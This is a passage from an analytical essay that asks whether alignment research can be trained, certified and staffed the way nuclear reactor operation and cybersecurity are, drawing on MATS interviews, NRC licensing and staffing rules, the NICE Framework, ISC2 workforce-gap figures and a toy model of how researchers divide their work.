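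Some of their other findings bear on how to train alignment researchers. For about ten years after graduation, the future winners' protégés averaged fewer citations than the comparison group, 28 a year against 37, but then they pulled ahead. Anyone who judged the two groups of mentors by their students' early output would have ranked the wrong group higher, and fellowships usually have only a few months of output to judge by. Protégés also did better when their mentor had fewer students.

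A few months may be too short for learning as well as for judging. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues analyzed 18,856 biomedical researchers in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018) and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors. This suggests that people still learn a lot from mentors after a doctorate.

There is also some evidence about the risk of learning from a single school of thought. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed more than 95,000 scientists and measured success by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. Those who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Scientists whose supervisors came from different intellectual backgrounds were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise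 none. A second mentor with different assumptions might therefore have helped Nollet's last pupil, but would also have been risky.

### A shortage of supervisors

If people learn judgment mainly under supervision, the number of good supervisors limits how many can learn it. Employers in AI safety say they have already reached this limit. The best evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newcomers with senior researchers. In early 2024, its staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical research.

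The 2025 interviewees described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse. If 50 senior researchers can each supervise four people, the field can train 200 at a time, whether 500 people apply or 5,000. Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision, which shuts out many juniors who might later have become supervisors. Some large organizations did have people free to supervise, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

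Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. If mentors with many students serve each one less well, as Ma and colleagues found, those 18 people probably weren't learning much judgment from their manager.

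*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, also concludes that senior mentors are scarce, but it relies partly on the MATS interviews, so it is not fully independent support. MATS Research describes its own study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also chose which organizations to interview, and because it exists to provide mentoring, it has an interest in finding that mentoring is scarce and valuable. Still, employers have no obvious reason to invent a shortage of supervisors, and several could more easily have blamed a shortage of applicants.

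One proposed solution is to hire more research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, so the pool of candidates is larger. Such a manager can keep projects on schedule and free up a senior colleague's time. But a manager with little research judgment probably can't teach it, just as Collins's physicists could not learn to build the laser from people who had never built one.

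### Why employers trust references

The shortage of supervisors also affects how employers hire. A bad hire takes up the time of a supervisor they can't replace, so they want strong evidence before hiring anyone. According to MATS Research, they most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they know. They consider this much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

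Relying on a colleague's endorsement makes sense if the goal is to find people with good judgment, though it may sound like favoritism. A colleague who was in the meetings knows who chose the question and who noticed that the first result was a mistake, which a good paper with a senior co-author doesn't show. The endorsement has to come from someone who can compare the candidate with other alignment researchers. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

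Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months. Some employers said that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. But others wanted four-week trials purely for assessment, so that they could screen four or five times as many candidates. MATS Research gives no data on how long it takes to recognize good judgment.

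The closest thing to an exam that Kidd describes is a work test set by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Applicants spend about ten hours on a small research project, using whatever AI tools they like, and present what they found. Kidd thinks the test is extremely good at selecting people. It covers all four parts of research judgment on a small scale, but an expert still has to decide which projects are interesting, which takes up some of the expert time that the field is short of.

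MATS tries to use that time carefully. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described a "chain of trust" in which a committee of experts chooses the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. At each step, MATS defers to whoever is best placed to judge. But a blind spot at the top of the chain gets passed down, and in a field with rival schools, a mentor may rate people highly because they share the mentor's assumptions. MATS supports many different research agendas, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

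Newcomers without connections are at a disadvantage for similar reasons. Kidd said that people who work in the field's shared offices in Berkeley and London hear a lot that nobody publishes, partly because researchers worry about how their honest opinions would look. Collins saw something similar among the laser builders, where only one of his twelve transfers began with a letter to a laboratory where the writer had no previous connection.

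### How much of the demand is teachable

The evidence so far supports the third premise of the case against the comparison, that alignment research needs judgment that the usual operational remedies don't produce. But employers' stated hiring preferences make this premise look weaker.

The MATS studies divide researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new research agendas. MATS cites Paul Christiano, an influential alignment theorist, as one example. Iterators run experiments and develop existing agendas. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but mostly manage people and projects. MATS says the categories are loose and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

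In 2024 the safety teams at the big AI companies mostly wanted Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Small organizations wanted Iterators too, while organizations of 10 to 30 people needed Amplifiers more. Hardly anybody was looking for Connectors. Some interviewees said they could use about 50 Iterators and 10 Amplifiers for every one or two Connectors. At the end of 2025, employers still strongly preferred Iterators. Kidd said very few people want to hire an "ideas guy", though everyone wants to be one.

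Someone who joins an existing agenda doesn't have to choose its central question, but does need to know machine learning, write good code and navigate a large codebase. MATS Research lists all of these among the skills that candidates lack. A course can teach most of them and a test can check them, much as in an operational field. The 2024 study describes a fairly simple way to produce an Iterator, which is to give someone with proven technical ability and an interest in AI safety a problem to solve and a supportive community. If most jobs are for Iterators, the premise is wrong about a good part of what employers need.

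I would be a mistake to conclude that Iterators don't need judgment.

When the podcast's host described them as essentially machine learning engineers, Kidd corrected him, saying they were scientists as well. They have to scope experiments, decide when to abandon them and interpret the results, often several times a week. MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill. A course might get someone onto a team sooner, but a supervisor would still have to teach them this judgment. The share of the work that a course can teach may also shrink, since many employers expect AI to take over routine experiments.

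The success of fellowships doesn't show how much judgment people can learn in one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS figure that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work in AI safety. But in 2024 the program's main research phase lasted only ten weeks, and MATS said it was more reliable to select applicants who were already 90% of the way there. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS picks the best people, not those it could improve the most. Many of them might have done well without the program. Comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out would better show what the program adds.

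### The case for training people who set agendas

MATS Research also offers a good reply to the argument from demand. People who can set new agendas, it says, may be worth more to the field than additional people for existing ones. Employers' vacancies reflect the agendas they already have. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. If the current agendas are aimed at the wrong problem, as Shimi feared might happen, hiring more Iterators will mostly produce more work on that problem.

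The 2024 study may also have undercounted the demand for Connectors, because its definition of technical AI safety favored work grounded in experiments. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a version of that study, objected that theoretical mathematics is plainly technical whether or not it relates to experiments. Alignment researchers agree least about which questions to ask in theoretical work on agents, so judgment about questions probably matters most there.

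The field has plenty of people who want to set research agendas. MATS received many applications from aspiring Connectors in 2024, but one interviewee complained that a lot of the "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. Nobody had a reliable way to train better ones. Connectors seemed to develop by reading widely and arguing with other researchers for a long time, and experts usually needed weeks of conversation to recognize a promising one. A program to train them would have to accept many failures, and might wait ten years to learn which graduates had succeeded.

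A more practical option is to train Iterators and give the best of them room to develop their own ideas. MATS leaned this way in 2024, reasoning that experienced Iterators often do well in jobs meant for Connectors. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. This may be partly because people with good ideas of their own tend to leave their mentor's topic. Even so, the finding is a reason to worry about a career path that keeps people on a supervisor's agenda for years.

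How much to invest in either type depends on what the field will need, and the interviews are weak evidence about that. In late 2025, most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. The 2024 interviewees also made predictions, but these did not consistently point in the same direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the newer study's author replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed this, but his impression was that they were directionally correct. MATS could find out more by asking the organizations it interviewed in 2024 whom they hired and which of those people now supervise others.

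## Defined competencies and credentials

Alignment employers rely on references partly because the field has no exam that they trust more, whereas nuclear plants have one. Most of the work of designing such an exam is establishing, before anyone writes a question, what the job consists of and what counts as doing it well.

### How nuclear plants turn a job into an exam

Plants train their operators under what regulators call a "systems approach to training". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), better known as 10 CFR Part 55, defines it by five elements. Suppose that operators sometimes have to start a backup pump:

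1. The plant analyzes the job and lists what operators have to do. Starting the pump when pressure falls is on the list.
2. The plant turns the list into learning objectives, which describe what trainees should be able to do afterwards. One might be to start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch.
3. Instructors design and give training based on the objectives, such as a simulated leak.
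4. During the training, they test whether each trainee has mastered the objectives.
5. The plant looks at how trained operators perform on the job and revises the training. If crews keep starting the pump late, the course changes.

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* uses the objective in step 2 as an example of a bad one. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it. Examiners also need a lower limit so that they agree in advance on what counts as failure.

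An alignment program could copy the first four steps for some skills, but the fifth would be slow because, as Ma and colleagues found, researchers' early output can be a misleading guide to their later success. A program that revised its training every year based on how recent graduates were doing might drop the parts that worked.

Candidates for a nuclear operator's license take a written exam and an operating test. The written exam draws on 14 topics, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. The operating test draws on 13 abilities, such as recognizing an alarm and responding correctly, or working with the crew while following the plant's procedures. Candidates do part of this test while walking through the plant and the rest in a simulator or, if the NRC approves, at the real controls. The plant that will employ them has to request the exam and show that it needs another operator,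 so people don't get licensed first and then look for work.

Senior operators, who direct the others, have to know seven more topics, including how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure. This tests judgment, but the candidate chooses among existing procedures, and the examiner knows which one is right.

Grading leaves some room for discretion. Under NRC rules published in 2021, a candidate loses three points for one critical mistake in the simulator and fails that part of the test for making more than one. The examiner can recommend failing a candidate with a passing score if a mistake would have had serious safety consequences, but NRC headquarters has to agree.

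The NRC is still finding weaknesses in this exam. In *Operator Licensing Program Office Update*, Anderson (2026) warned exam writers that some questions in an older bank on reactor fundamentals may be badly constructed or too easy, and reminded them that the limits they set for a critical task must make it possible to either pass or fail the task. The NRC is still collecting pass rates, which show how hard the exam is but not whether it predicts good work. Its predictive value is difficult to test because the law bars people who fail from operating the controls.

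The NRC can also waive the exam for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant. As proof of past performance, it may accept a statement from the previous employer, which must give the person's duties and approximate hours at the controls. This is in effect a reference, like the ones alignment employers ask for, but it is easier to interpret because an operator's duties at one plant are much like those at another.

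### One role in the NICE Framework

Cybersecurity has nothing like Part 55. The closest thing is the NICE Framework, a catalog of security work that the US standards agency NIST maintains and that employers can choose whether to use. In *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)*, Petersen, Santos and colleagues (2020) describe a work role as a group of tasks that somebody is responsible for. Each task statement names an activity, and knowledge and skill statements describe what a person needs to carry it out. Knowledge means concepts the person can recall, and a skill is "the capacity to perform an observable action". NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) describes a version with 962 task statements, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skill statements.

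One of the roles is digital evidence analysis, which NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025) defines as identifying, collecting, examining and preserving digital evidence with controlled and documented techniques. NICCS, the US government's website on cybersecurity careers, lists "Document original condition of digital evidence" among the role's tasks. It also lists knowledge of chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence, and skill in processing digital evidence. An analyst who receives a seized laptop would therefore record its condition before touching anything and log everyone who handles it, so that a court can be confident nobody altered the files.

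These statements describe what the analyst does but don't set a standard for doing it well. An analyst who forgets to note that the laptop was switched on has still partly documented its condition. The NRC would want to know which omissions count as failure, but the NICE Framework leaves that to whoever assesses the analyst.

Assessors can test the same competency in very different ways. Petersen and colleagues describe two hypothetical versions of a data analysis competency with identical descriptions. In one, an employer gives candidates a data set and watches them analyze it in a lab. In the other, a certifying body gives them a written test, possibly on paper. Candidates who passed either assessment could say they had demonstrated competence in data analysis, even if those who took the written test had never analyzed any data.

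The framework is meant to cover judgment. One of its examples of a complex skill is coming up with a hypothesis about how an attacker got past an intrusion detection system. An examiner can test this by staging an attack, because the examiner then knows what happened. But NIST deletes statements that are too vague to be useful. In 2026 it removed "Skill in allocating resources" as overly broad, and it would probably remove "Skill in choosing promising research questions" for the same reason. Even if NIST kept that statement, an examiner would have no known answer to compare the candidate's choice with.

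### What an employer learns from a certificate

Employers use certificates because they can't observe directly how well an applicant will work. Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them could do it well. All of them have taken an exam that 90% of the capable people pass, along with 30% of the others. Then 18 capable people and 24 others hold the certificate, so the share of certificate holders who can do the job is

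18 / (18 + 24) ≈ 43%.

The certificate is useful because its holders are more likely to be capable than applicants picked at random, who have only a 20% chance. But most holders are still not capable, so an employer can't assume that any given holder is.

The results are worse if many of the best applicants never take the exam. If half of the capable people taught themselves and skipped it, only 9 of them would hold the certificate, along with the same 24 others. The share of certificate holders who can do the job would fall to 27%. An employer who interviewed only certificate holders would also miss 11 of the 20 people who could do the job.

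In the closing chapter of the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), "Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity," a committee of the US National Academies said certificates could help employers vet candidates but could also give them "false certainty" about who is best suited to a job. The committee considered this risk especially high in cybersecurity, where some of the most effective people are self-taught hackers. Some security workers leave certificates off their resumes because they think some employers will see certificates as a sign of weaker technical ability.

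The committee also noted that certificates may be most valuable to organizations that can't easily judge applicants themselves because they lack security expertise. Most alignment employers do have staff who can recognize good work, but those staff don't have enough time, so an accurate certificate would help mainly by shortening the list of applicants. It might also help newcomers who don't know anyone able to recommend them. An inaccurate certificate would help neither employers nor newcomers, and would add another expense for the newcomers.

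### The criteria of 2013

The committee mainly asked when an occupation should become a profession. It listed six mechanisms that usually go with professional status: a test, a course of study, a long period of mentored experience, continuing education, a license, and enforceable ethical standards. A field can be a profession without all six. Alignment research already relies heavily on mentored experience, so someone could advocate making it more professional without proposing an exam.

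The committee recommended that governments and others professionalize an occupation only if it has well-defined characteristics:

- stable knowledge and skills, on which people can be judged to a generally agreed standard
- stable roles and responsibilities, with boundaries that separate the occupation from others
- well-defined career ladders that connect to the test, license or other mechanism
- ethical standards that members of the profession have agreed on.

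An occupation doesn't need all of these, but the more it has, the readier it is. The committee also required credible evidence of problems in the existing workforce, such as missing skills or a lack of accountability. Advocates have to make a compelling case that the measure they propose would fix each problem they identify, and the benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks.

Professionalization can shrink the workforce it was supposed to improve. The committee said it can attract people to a field but also restrict entry. People who moved into security from general IT jobs may leave when they face new requirements. Standards take time to agree on and may be out of date when they appear. People may also stop learning once they have the certificate.

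By these criteria, the committee found that cybersecurity as a whole wasn't ready to be professionalized. The field covered too many different jobs, and its technologies and threats were changing too fast. The committee noted only one compelling and widely accepted case for professionalizing, digital forensics for use in court. Procedures and law define that work fairly narrowly, and the right mechanism was clearly a certificate that people renew as accepted techniques change. Even then, some agencies that employed forensic examiners didn't favor outside certification.

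The main objection to contrasting cybersecurity with alignment research is that cybersecurity may have lacked defined competencies too. If experts couldn't find a stable body of knowledge in cybersecurity in 2013, when many employers already asked for certificates, then this lack doesn't set alignment research apart.

NIST has since described security work in much more detail. Its March 2025 catalog had 41 work roles, and it added another in April 2026. Starting with the 2025 release, it has also matched knowledge and skills to each task for five roles. Digital evidence analysis, the committee's exception, is one of these most closely specified roles. The FBI led its revision, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025).

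More parts of cybersecurity would probably meet the criteria today, as the committee expected, but it's less clear that the whole field would. Analysts like those in the study by Banstola and colleagues still rely on local knowledge that no national exam could cover.

The objection weakens the contrast between the two fields, but it doesn't support using cybersecurity as a model for alignment. If certificates became common in cybersecurity before most of its occupations were well defined, their popularity is poor evidence that they work. Reactor operation better shows what a defined competency can do, but it is much less like research than cybersecurity is.

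### Applying the criteria to two jobs

The committee warned against treating a broad field as one occupation, so it makes sense to apply its criteria to a narrow AI safety job as well as to alignment research. Suppose an AI company hires someone to run the same 20 safety tests on every new version of a model. This tester checks the settings, runs the tests, makes sure none crashed, records the scores, and reports any that exceed a set limit.

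Alignment research doesn't yet have the generally agreed standard that the committee asked for. A certifying body could test the knowledge that alignment researchers share, including machine learning, statistics and programming, and someone who passed would probably be a competent machine learning engineer. But other people who work on AI need the same knowledge, and researchers disagree about much of what is specific to alignment. A candidate for a certificate in interpretability might get a high mark from Google DeepMind's team and a low one from a critic of its pragmatic approach.

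The job of testing AI models has defined competencies, or could soon. An examiner could give candidates the records of a test run with three hidden faults, such as the wrong version of the model, answers cut off halfway, and scoring software that counts refusals as misbehavior. Candidates would have an hour to find all three, and any two examiners would give the same mark. The exam would show whether candidates can run the tests properly, but not whether they know when to distrust a score, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0%.

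Roles in alignment research are loosely defined, and experienced people often fit more than one of MATS's three types. The boundary between alignment research and commercial development is also unclear, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. The tester's role is much clearer, at least within one company. Another company might also expect its tester to write new tests, and a certificate for the first job would be weak evidence that someone could do the second.

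Alignment research may have a clearer career ladder than testing. A newcomer can do a fellowship, join a team as an Iterator and eventually supervise others. The early steps relate to mentored experience, one of the committee's six mechanisms, but many people get stuck there because there are too few supervisors. It's not obvious what a tester would be promoted to. Some testers might want to move into research, where a testing certificate would be of little use.

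Neither job has an enforced, profession-wide code of ethics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes written rules for research, but they aren't an agreed standard. Still, this may be the easiest criterion to meet, because people who disagree about methods can agree not to hide a failed experiment. The committee thought codes of ethics had few drawbacks, although a narrow one could rule out legitimate attacks on computer systems. A code for alignment researchers would have to allow similar work, since some of them deliberately train models to misbehave so they can study them. A tester's code could be short, requiring only that testers report every run and not change a score because the company dislikes it.

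The last criterion is whether the workforce has an identified problem that the measure would fix. There is some evidence of a problem in alignment research, because employers told MATS Research they lacked people with good research judgment and people to supervise them. But nobody has made a compelling case that an exam would produce either.

The testing job is defined well enough for a certificate, but there isn't much reason to create one yet, because it isn't clear that the testing workforce is deficient. The faults that Wang and Brown described in Seoul were in the tests, and certifying the people who run them wouldn't remove those faults. There could be more reason to create a certificate if regulators began to rely on test results as courts rely on forensic evidence. They would want to know that whoever produced the scores was competent and honest, and a certificate could help establish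 competence.

### The AI certificates already on offer

Certificates with "AI" in the name already exist, but they are for work other than alignment research. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, launched Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) in 2025 for people who already held CISM or CISSP, two established security certificates. The exam covers running an organization's AI program, managing AI risks, and AI technologies and security controls. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), which covers the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how an organization should oversee the AI systems it builds or uses.

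Both are multiple-choice exams. They could help a bank find someone to write rules for its staff's use of chatbots, or to check whether its lending software complies with the law. Candidates don't have to train a model, design an experiment or work out why a model misbehaved, so an alignment team would learn little about them from the results.

NIST has also begun to define competence in AI security. In December 2025 it published 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements on understanding AI systems and using them securely. Its list for cyber resilience, the ability of systems to withstand attacks and recover from them, is more balanced, with 56 knowledge statements and 67 skill statements. The difference may only reflect who drafted the lists, or people may find it easier to agree on what an AI security specialist should know than on what they should be able to do. A certificate based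 on the AI list would probably test mostly recall.

Counts of certificate holders are more likely to mislead outsiders than alignment employers. A government or donor who wanted to know whether enough people work on AI safety might use these counts because they are easy to get. But most of the holders would be auditors, lawyers and security managers, and their number could grow by thousands without adding anyone who does alignment research.

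## Whether anyone can say how many people are needed

A donor would learn little from even an accurate count of alignment researchers without knowing how many the field should have. US regulators need only one multiplication to work out how many people should run a nuclear reactor.

### The staffing standard for a reactor

A staffing standard sets the number of people required for a defined workload. The US rule for reactor crews is in section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear regulations, and the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2005) reproduces its table of minimums. A site with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is operating. It needs one of each during a cold shutdown or refueling.

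Reactors run day and night, so a plant needs several crews. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) restates an older criterion for large plants, under which a plant must have enough licensed people for at least five shift rotations. The minimum for one reactor is therefore

(2 senior operators + 2 operators) × 5 rotations = 20 licensed people.

Four crews would be too few. A week has 168 hours, so each crew would spend 42 hours in the control room even if nobody were on leave, sick or in training. With five crews, each spends about 34 hours there.

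The number of operators needed changes predictably with the workload. Two operating reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators per shift, or 25 people in all. If each reactor has its own control room, the site needs three senior operators and four operators per shift, or 35 people in all. A company deciding whether to build a second control room can therefore work out that it would require at least ten more licensed people.

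The table still rests on a judgment about acceptable risk. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required only an operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. It raised the minimum in 1983, after studies by the agency, the industry and others. According to the 2005 guidance, the policy is to have enough operators to run the plant safely plus one more, in case something happens to one of them. The minimum covers only licensed operators, not the many other workers a plant needs, such as engineers and maintenance staff.

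The table doesn't fit new kinds of reactor well, and the NRC acknowledges that its old minimums could require too many or too few operators at plants licensed under Part 53, its newer rules. Companies licensing plants under Part 53 propose their own minimum and justify it by analysis. Suppose a company designs a reactor that cools itself by natural convection if the pumps fail. The company lists the functions that keep the plant safe and decides which ones people will perform. It breaks those functions into tasks, groups the tasks into jobs, and proposes a crew of two. Then it tests whether two people can cope with the most demanding conditions. The NRC calls this test the most important step to review. If the crew falls behind during a simulated accident, the company has to add a person or change the design.

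NRC staff have already accepted this kind of evidence. They approved a plan from NuScale, which designs small reactors, to do without the engineer who normally advises each shift, based partly on a staffing test and an analysis of the operators' tasks. Part 53 also requires a plant to explain how its crew will get engineering help in situations that procedures and training don't cover.

The figure of 20 therefore makes nuclear staffing look more settled than it is. But a company that can't use the table still has a list of tasks and a way to check whether its crew is too small.

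### How ISC2 arrived at 10.2 million

The best-known staffing figure in cybersecurity comes from ISC2, the membership organization that awards the CISSP certificate, which used to publish an annual estimate of the global workforce gap. *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (ISC2, 2024) put the workforce at 5,468,173 people and the gap at 4,763,963, for a total of about 10.2 million people needed.

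These figures are extrapolated from a survey, not counted from payrolls. In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research company Forrester surveyed 15,852 people who were responsible for security at their organizations. ISC2 combined the answers with government data on the number of businesses of each size, other published estimates, and its own figures from earlier years. It used the resulting estimate for the United States as the baseline for the rest of the world.

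ISC2 calculated the gap as follows:

gap = (people organizations would like to employ over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose organizations employ 600 people and want 1,000, and that 100 people will enter the field while 40 leave. The gap is then (1,000 − 600) − (100 − 40) = 340. But elsewhere in the same study, ISC2 describes the gap as the number of people organizations require minus the number already working, which would be 400 here.

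The total of 10.2 million has a similar problem. In the example, adding the workforce to the gap gives 600 + 340 = 940, although organizations wanted 1,000. ISC2 also included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce because it lacked reliable data, so the total includes the security workers those two countries lack but not the ones they have.

A more serious weakness is that the formula relies on what organizations "would like". ISC2 said that the gap was not an estimate of job openings and that it ignored whether organizations could afford to hire. A security manager who has ten staff but thinks fifteen would be right adds five people to the gap, even if the company has frozen hiring. The manager doesn't have to consider what the company would give up to hire them.

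The 2024 results show how much such a measure can diverge from the labor market. The gap grew by 19.1% in a year when the workforce grew by 0.1%. Among respondents, 37% reported budget cuts and 25% layoffs in their security departments. Their main reason for being short of staff was now a lack of money, where previously it had been a lack of suitable people. Yet the estimated total number needed rose by about 700,000 from 2023, when it was 9.5 million according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*.

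Much of this gap is not a labor shortage as Barnow and colleagues define it, because employers weren't trying to fill the posts at the current wage. There may still be what they call a social demand shortage, because customers bear part of the harm when a company loses their data. But a survey of security staff can't show how large that shortage is. ISC2 also sells certificates, so it benefits when people believe the field needs many more workers.

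### Why ISC2 stopped publishing the gap

The next study, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), did not estimate the workforce gap. ISC2 explained that respondents in 2024 and 2025 considered critical skills more important than additional people. In a year, the share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% to 59%, and the share who thought their team had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%.

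ISC2 presented the change as a response to what security workers had told it, and did not disown the earlier estimates. In an article about the same survey, ISC2 (2025) described the gap as based on the "perceived number of additional people needed". That description is fair and would have been a useful warning beside the earlier headlines.

Asking about skills instead of headcount doesn't solve the underlying problem. Only 5% of respondents said their team had no skills needs, and few managers seem likely to say their staff have nothing left to learn. ISC2 does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December, so it isn't clear whether the gap estimate will return.

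Job advertisements measure demand, and employers have at least some reason to take them seriously. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reported that postings were at a four-year low. CyberSN sells recruitment services, and one advertisement can cover several hires or none. Still, a college that expanded its courses because of the 2024 gap might now be sending graduates into a market with about a quarter fewer advertisements than the year before.

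Security teams could calculate some of their staffing the way nuclear plants do. Suppose a security operations center receives 300 severe alerts a day and each takes an analyst 15 minutes, which is within the range that *SherAgent* reported. That is 75 hours of work, so if each analyst can spend six hours of a shift on alerts, the center needs 13 analysts a day. Its manager can check the answer by watching whether the queue grows. The method works less well for tier 3 analysts, who hunt for intruders that no alert has caught, because they have no queue from which to judge when they have done enough.

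### Two thousand fellows and no total

Most alignment research, like the hunt for undetected intruders, has no workload that anyone can count. Some AI safety jobs, such as auditing models, may be exceptions. Researchers publish lists of open problems, but nobody knows how many years of work each problem will take or whether the lists contain the right problems. There is no agreed figure for how many alignment researchers the world needs, and no agreed method for calculating one.

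Training programs have grown quickly without a figure for how many people are needed. A rough estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. By comparison, Shallow Review's estimates for pragmatic and ambitious interpretability in 2025 add up to the equivalent of 130 to 260 full-time researchers.

Adding up each program's fellows counts some people more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If 2,000 people took part in a year and 200 of them did two fellowships, the programs would report a total of 2,200 fellows.

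Even a perfect count couldn't show whether 2,000 newcomers a year is too many or too few. Someone who thinks alignment depends on a few deep insights might be content with a hundred very good researchers, while someone who wants several independent teams to study every major model could justify thousands. The scarcity of supervisors limits how many people the field can train well but doesn't show how many it needs.

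Acceptance rates aren't enough to work out how many people are needed either. MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and many other fellowships now accept fewer than 3%. Such low rates can exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because many people apply to several programs. Suppose 100 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, which have three places each. Every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 30 of the 100 people can get a place.

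A fellowship can also have a low acceptance rate and still have empty places. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they couldn't find enough applicants who met their standard. They may also be missing good applicants, because staff with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each. A donor who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell whether the program needs more places, better applicants or more time to choose among them.

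The number of places mostly reflects how many people programs can fund and supervise. MATS (2026) is moving to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a figure of about 120 fellows per cohort, so three cohorts would make roughly 360 places a year. Pivotal, another fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant there guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed about the same for two years because capacity had grown along with interest. If so, the field was growing as fast as interest in joining it, which is not necessarily the right rate.

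Somebody could easily use ISC2's formula to estimate a workforce gap in alignment research, by asking every AI company and nonprofit how many alignment researchers it would like to employ next year, then subtracting the current researchers and the expected newcomers. The estimate would have the same faults as ISC2's. A research director who would like fifty more people, but has neither the money to pay them nor the senior staff to supervise them, would add fifty to the gap.

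### What one more researcher adds

A donor with money for one more researcher needs to know only what that person would add, not the ideal size of the field. What they would add depends on what everyone else is doing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with chemists who have two methods for discovering the structure of a molecule. If they all choose the method that looks more likely to work, nobody tries the other, though the community might do better if some of them did.

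The same reasoning applies to alignment. Suppose there are two approaches to making a powerful AI system safe. Approach A might be a new kind of training, and approach B a way of detecting bad intentions in the system's internal computations. Suppose also that each approach has this chance of success when n people work on it:

A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>)

These numbers are invented. The 0.5 means A has at most a 50% chance of working, however many people try it, because the idea behind it may be wrong. The 0.8 means each new person closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%. The first person on A adds 10 percentage points, the second 8, and the third 6.4.

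If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that both fail. With 12 people on A and 8 on B, A has a 46.6% chance and B has a 25.0% chance, so the combined chance is

1 − (1 − 0.466) × (1 − 0.250) ≈ 60%.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 40 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 64% |

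Doubling the number of people on A from 20 to 40 adds less than one point, while moving 8 of the original 20 to B adds more than ten points without hiring anyone. With 20 people already on A, a 21st would add about 0.1 points there but about 3 points as the first person on B. Someone who knew only that the field had 20 researchers could not say whether it needed another.

Kitcher also argued that ambition can help spread researchers across approaches. Suppose the credit for a successful approach is equally likely to go to anyone who worked on it, and all 20 researchers want the best chance of getting it. Researchers would join A until it became crowded, and then some would prefer B, where they had fewer rivals. They would settle at 14 on A and 6 on B. That split gives a 59% chance of success, almost as good as the best possible split, even though nobody was trying to help the field.

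The example is much simpler than alignment research. If the two approaches share a mistaken assumption, they may fail together. In the extreme case where B can succeed only if A does, splitting 20 people into 12 on A and 8 on B gives a 47% chance of success, slightly lower than putting everyone on A.

The result also depends heavily on how quickly extra people stop being useful. If 0.8 is replaced with 0.98, each person closes only a fiftieth of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Twenty people on A then have a 17% chance and forty have a 28% chance, so the second twenty are well worth hiring. The number of alignment researchers needed depends on which case the field is more like, and nobody has measured this.

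### Whether newcomers choose the easier problems

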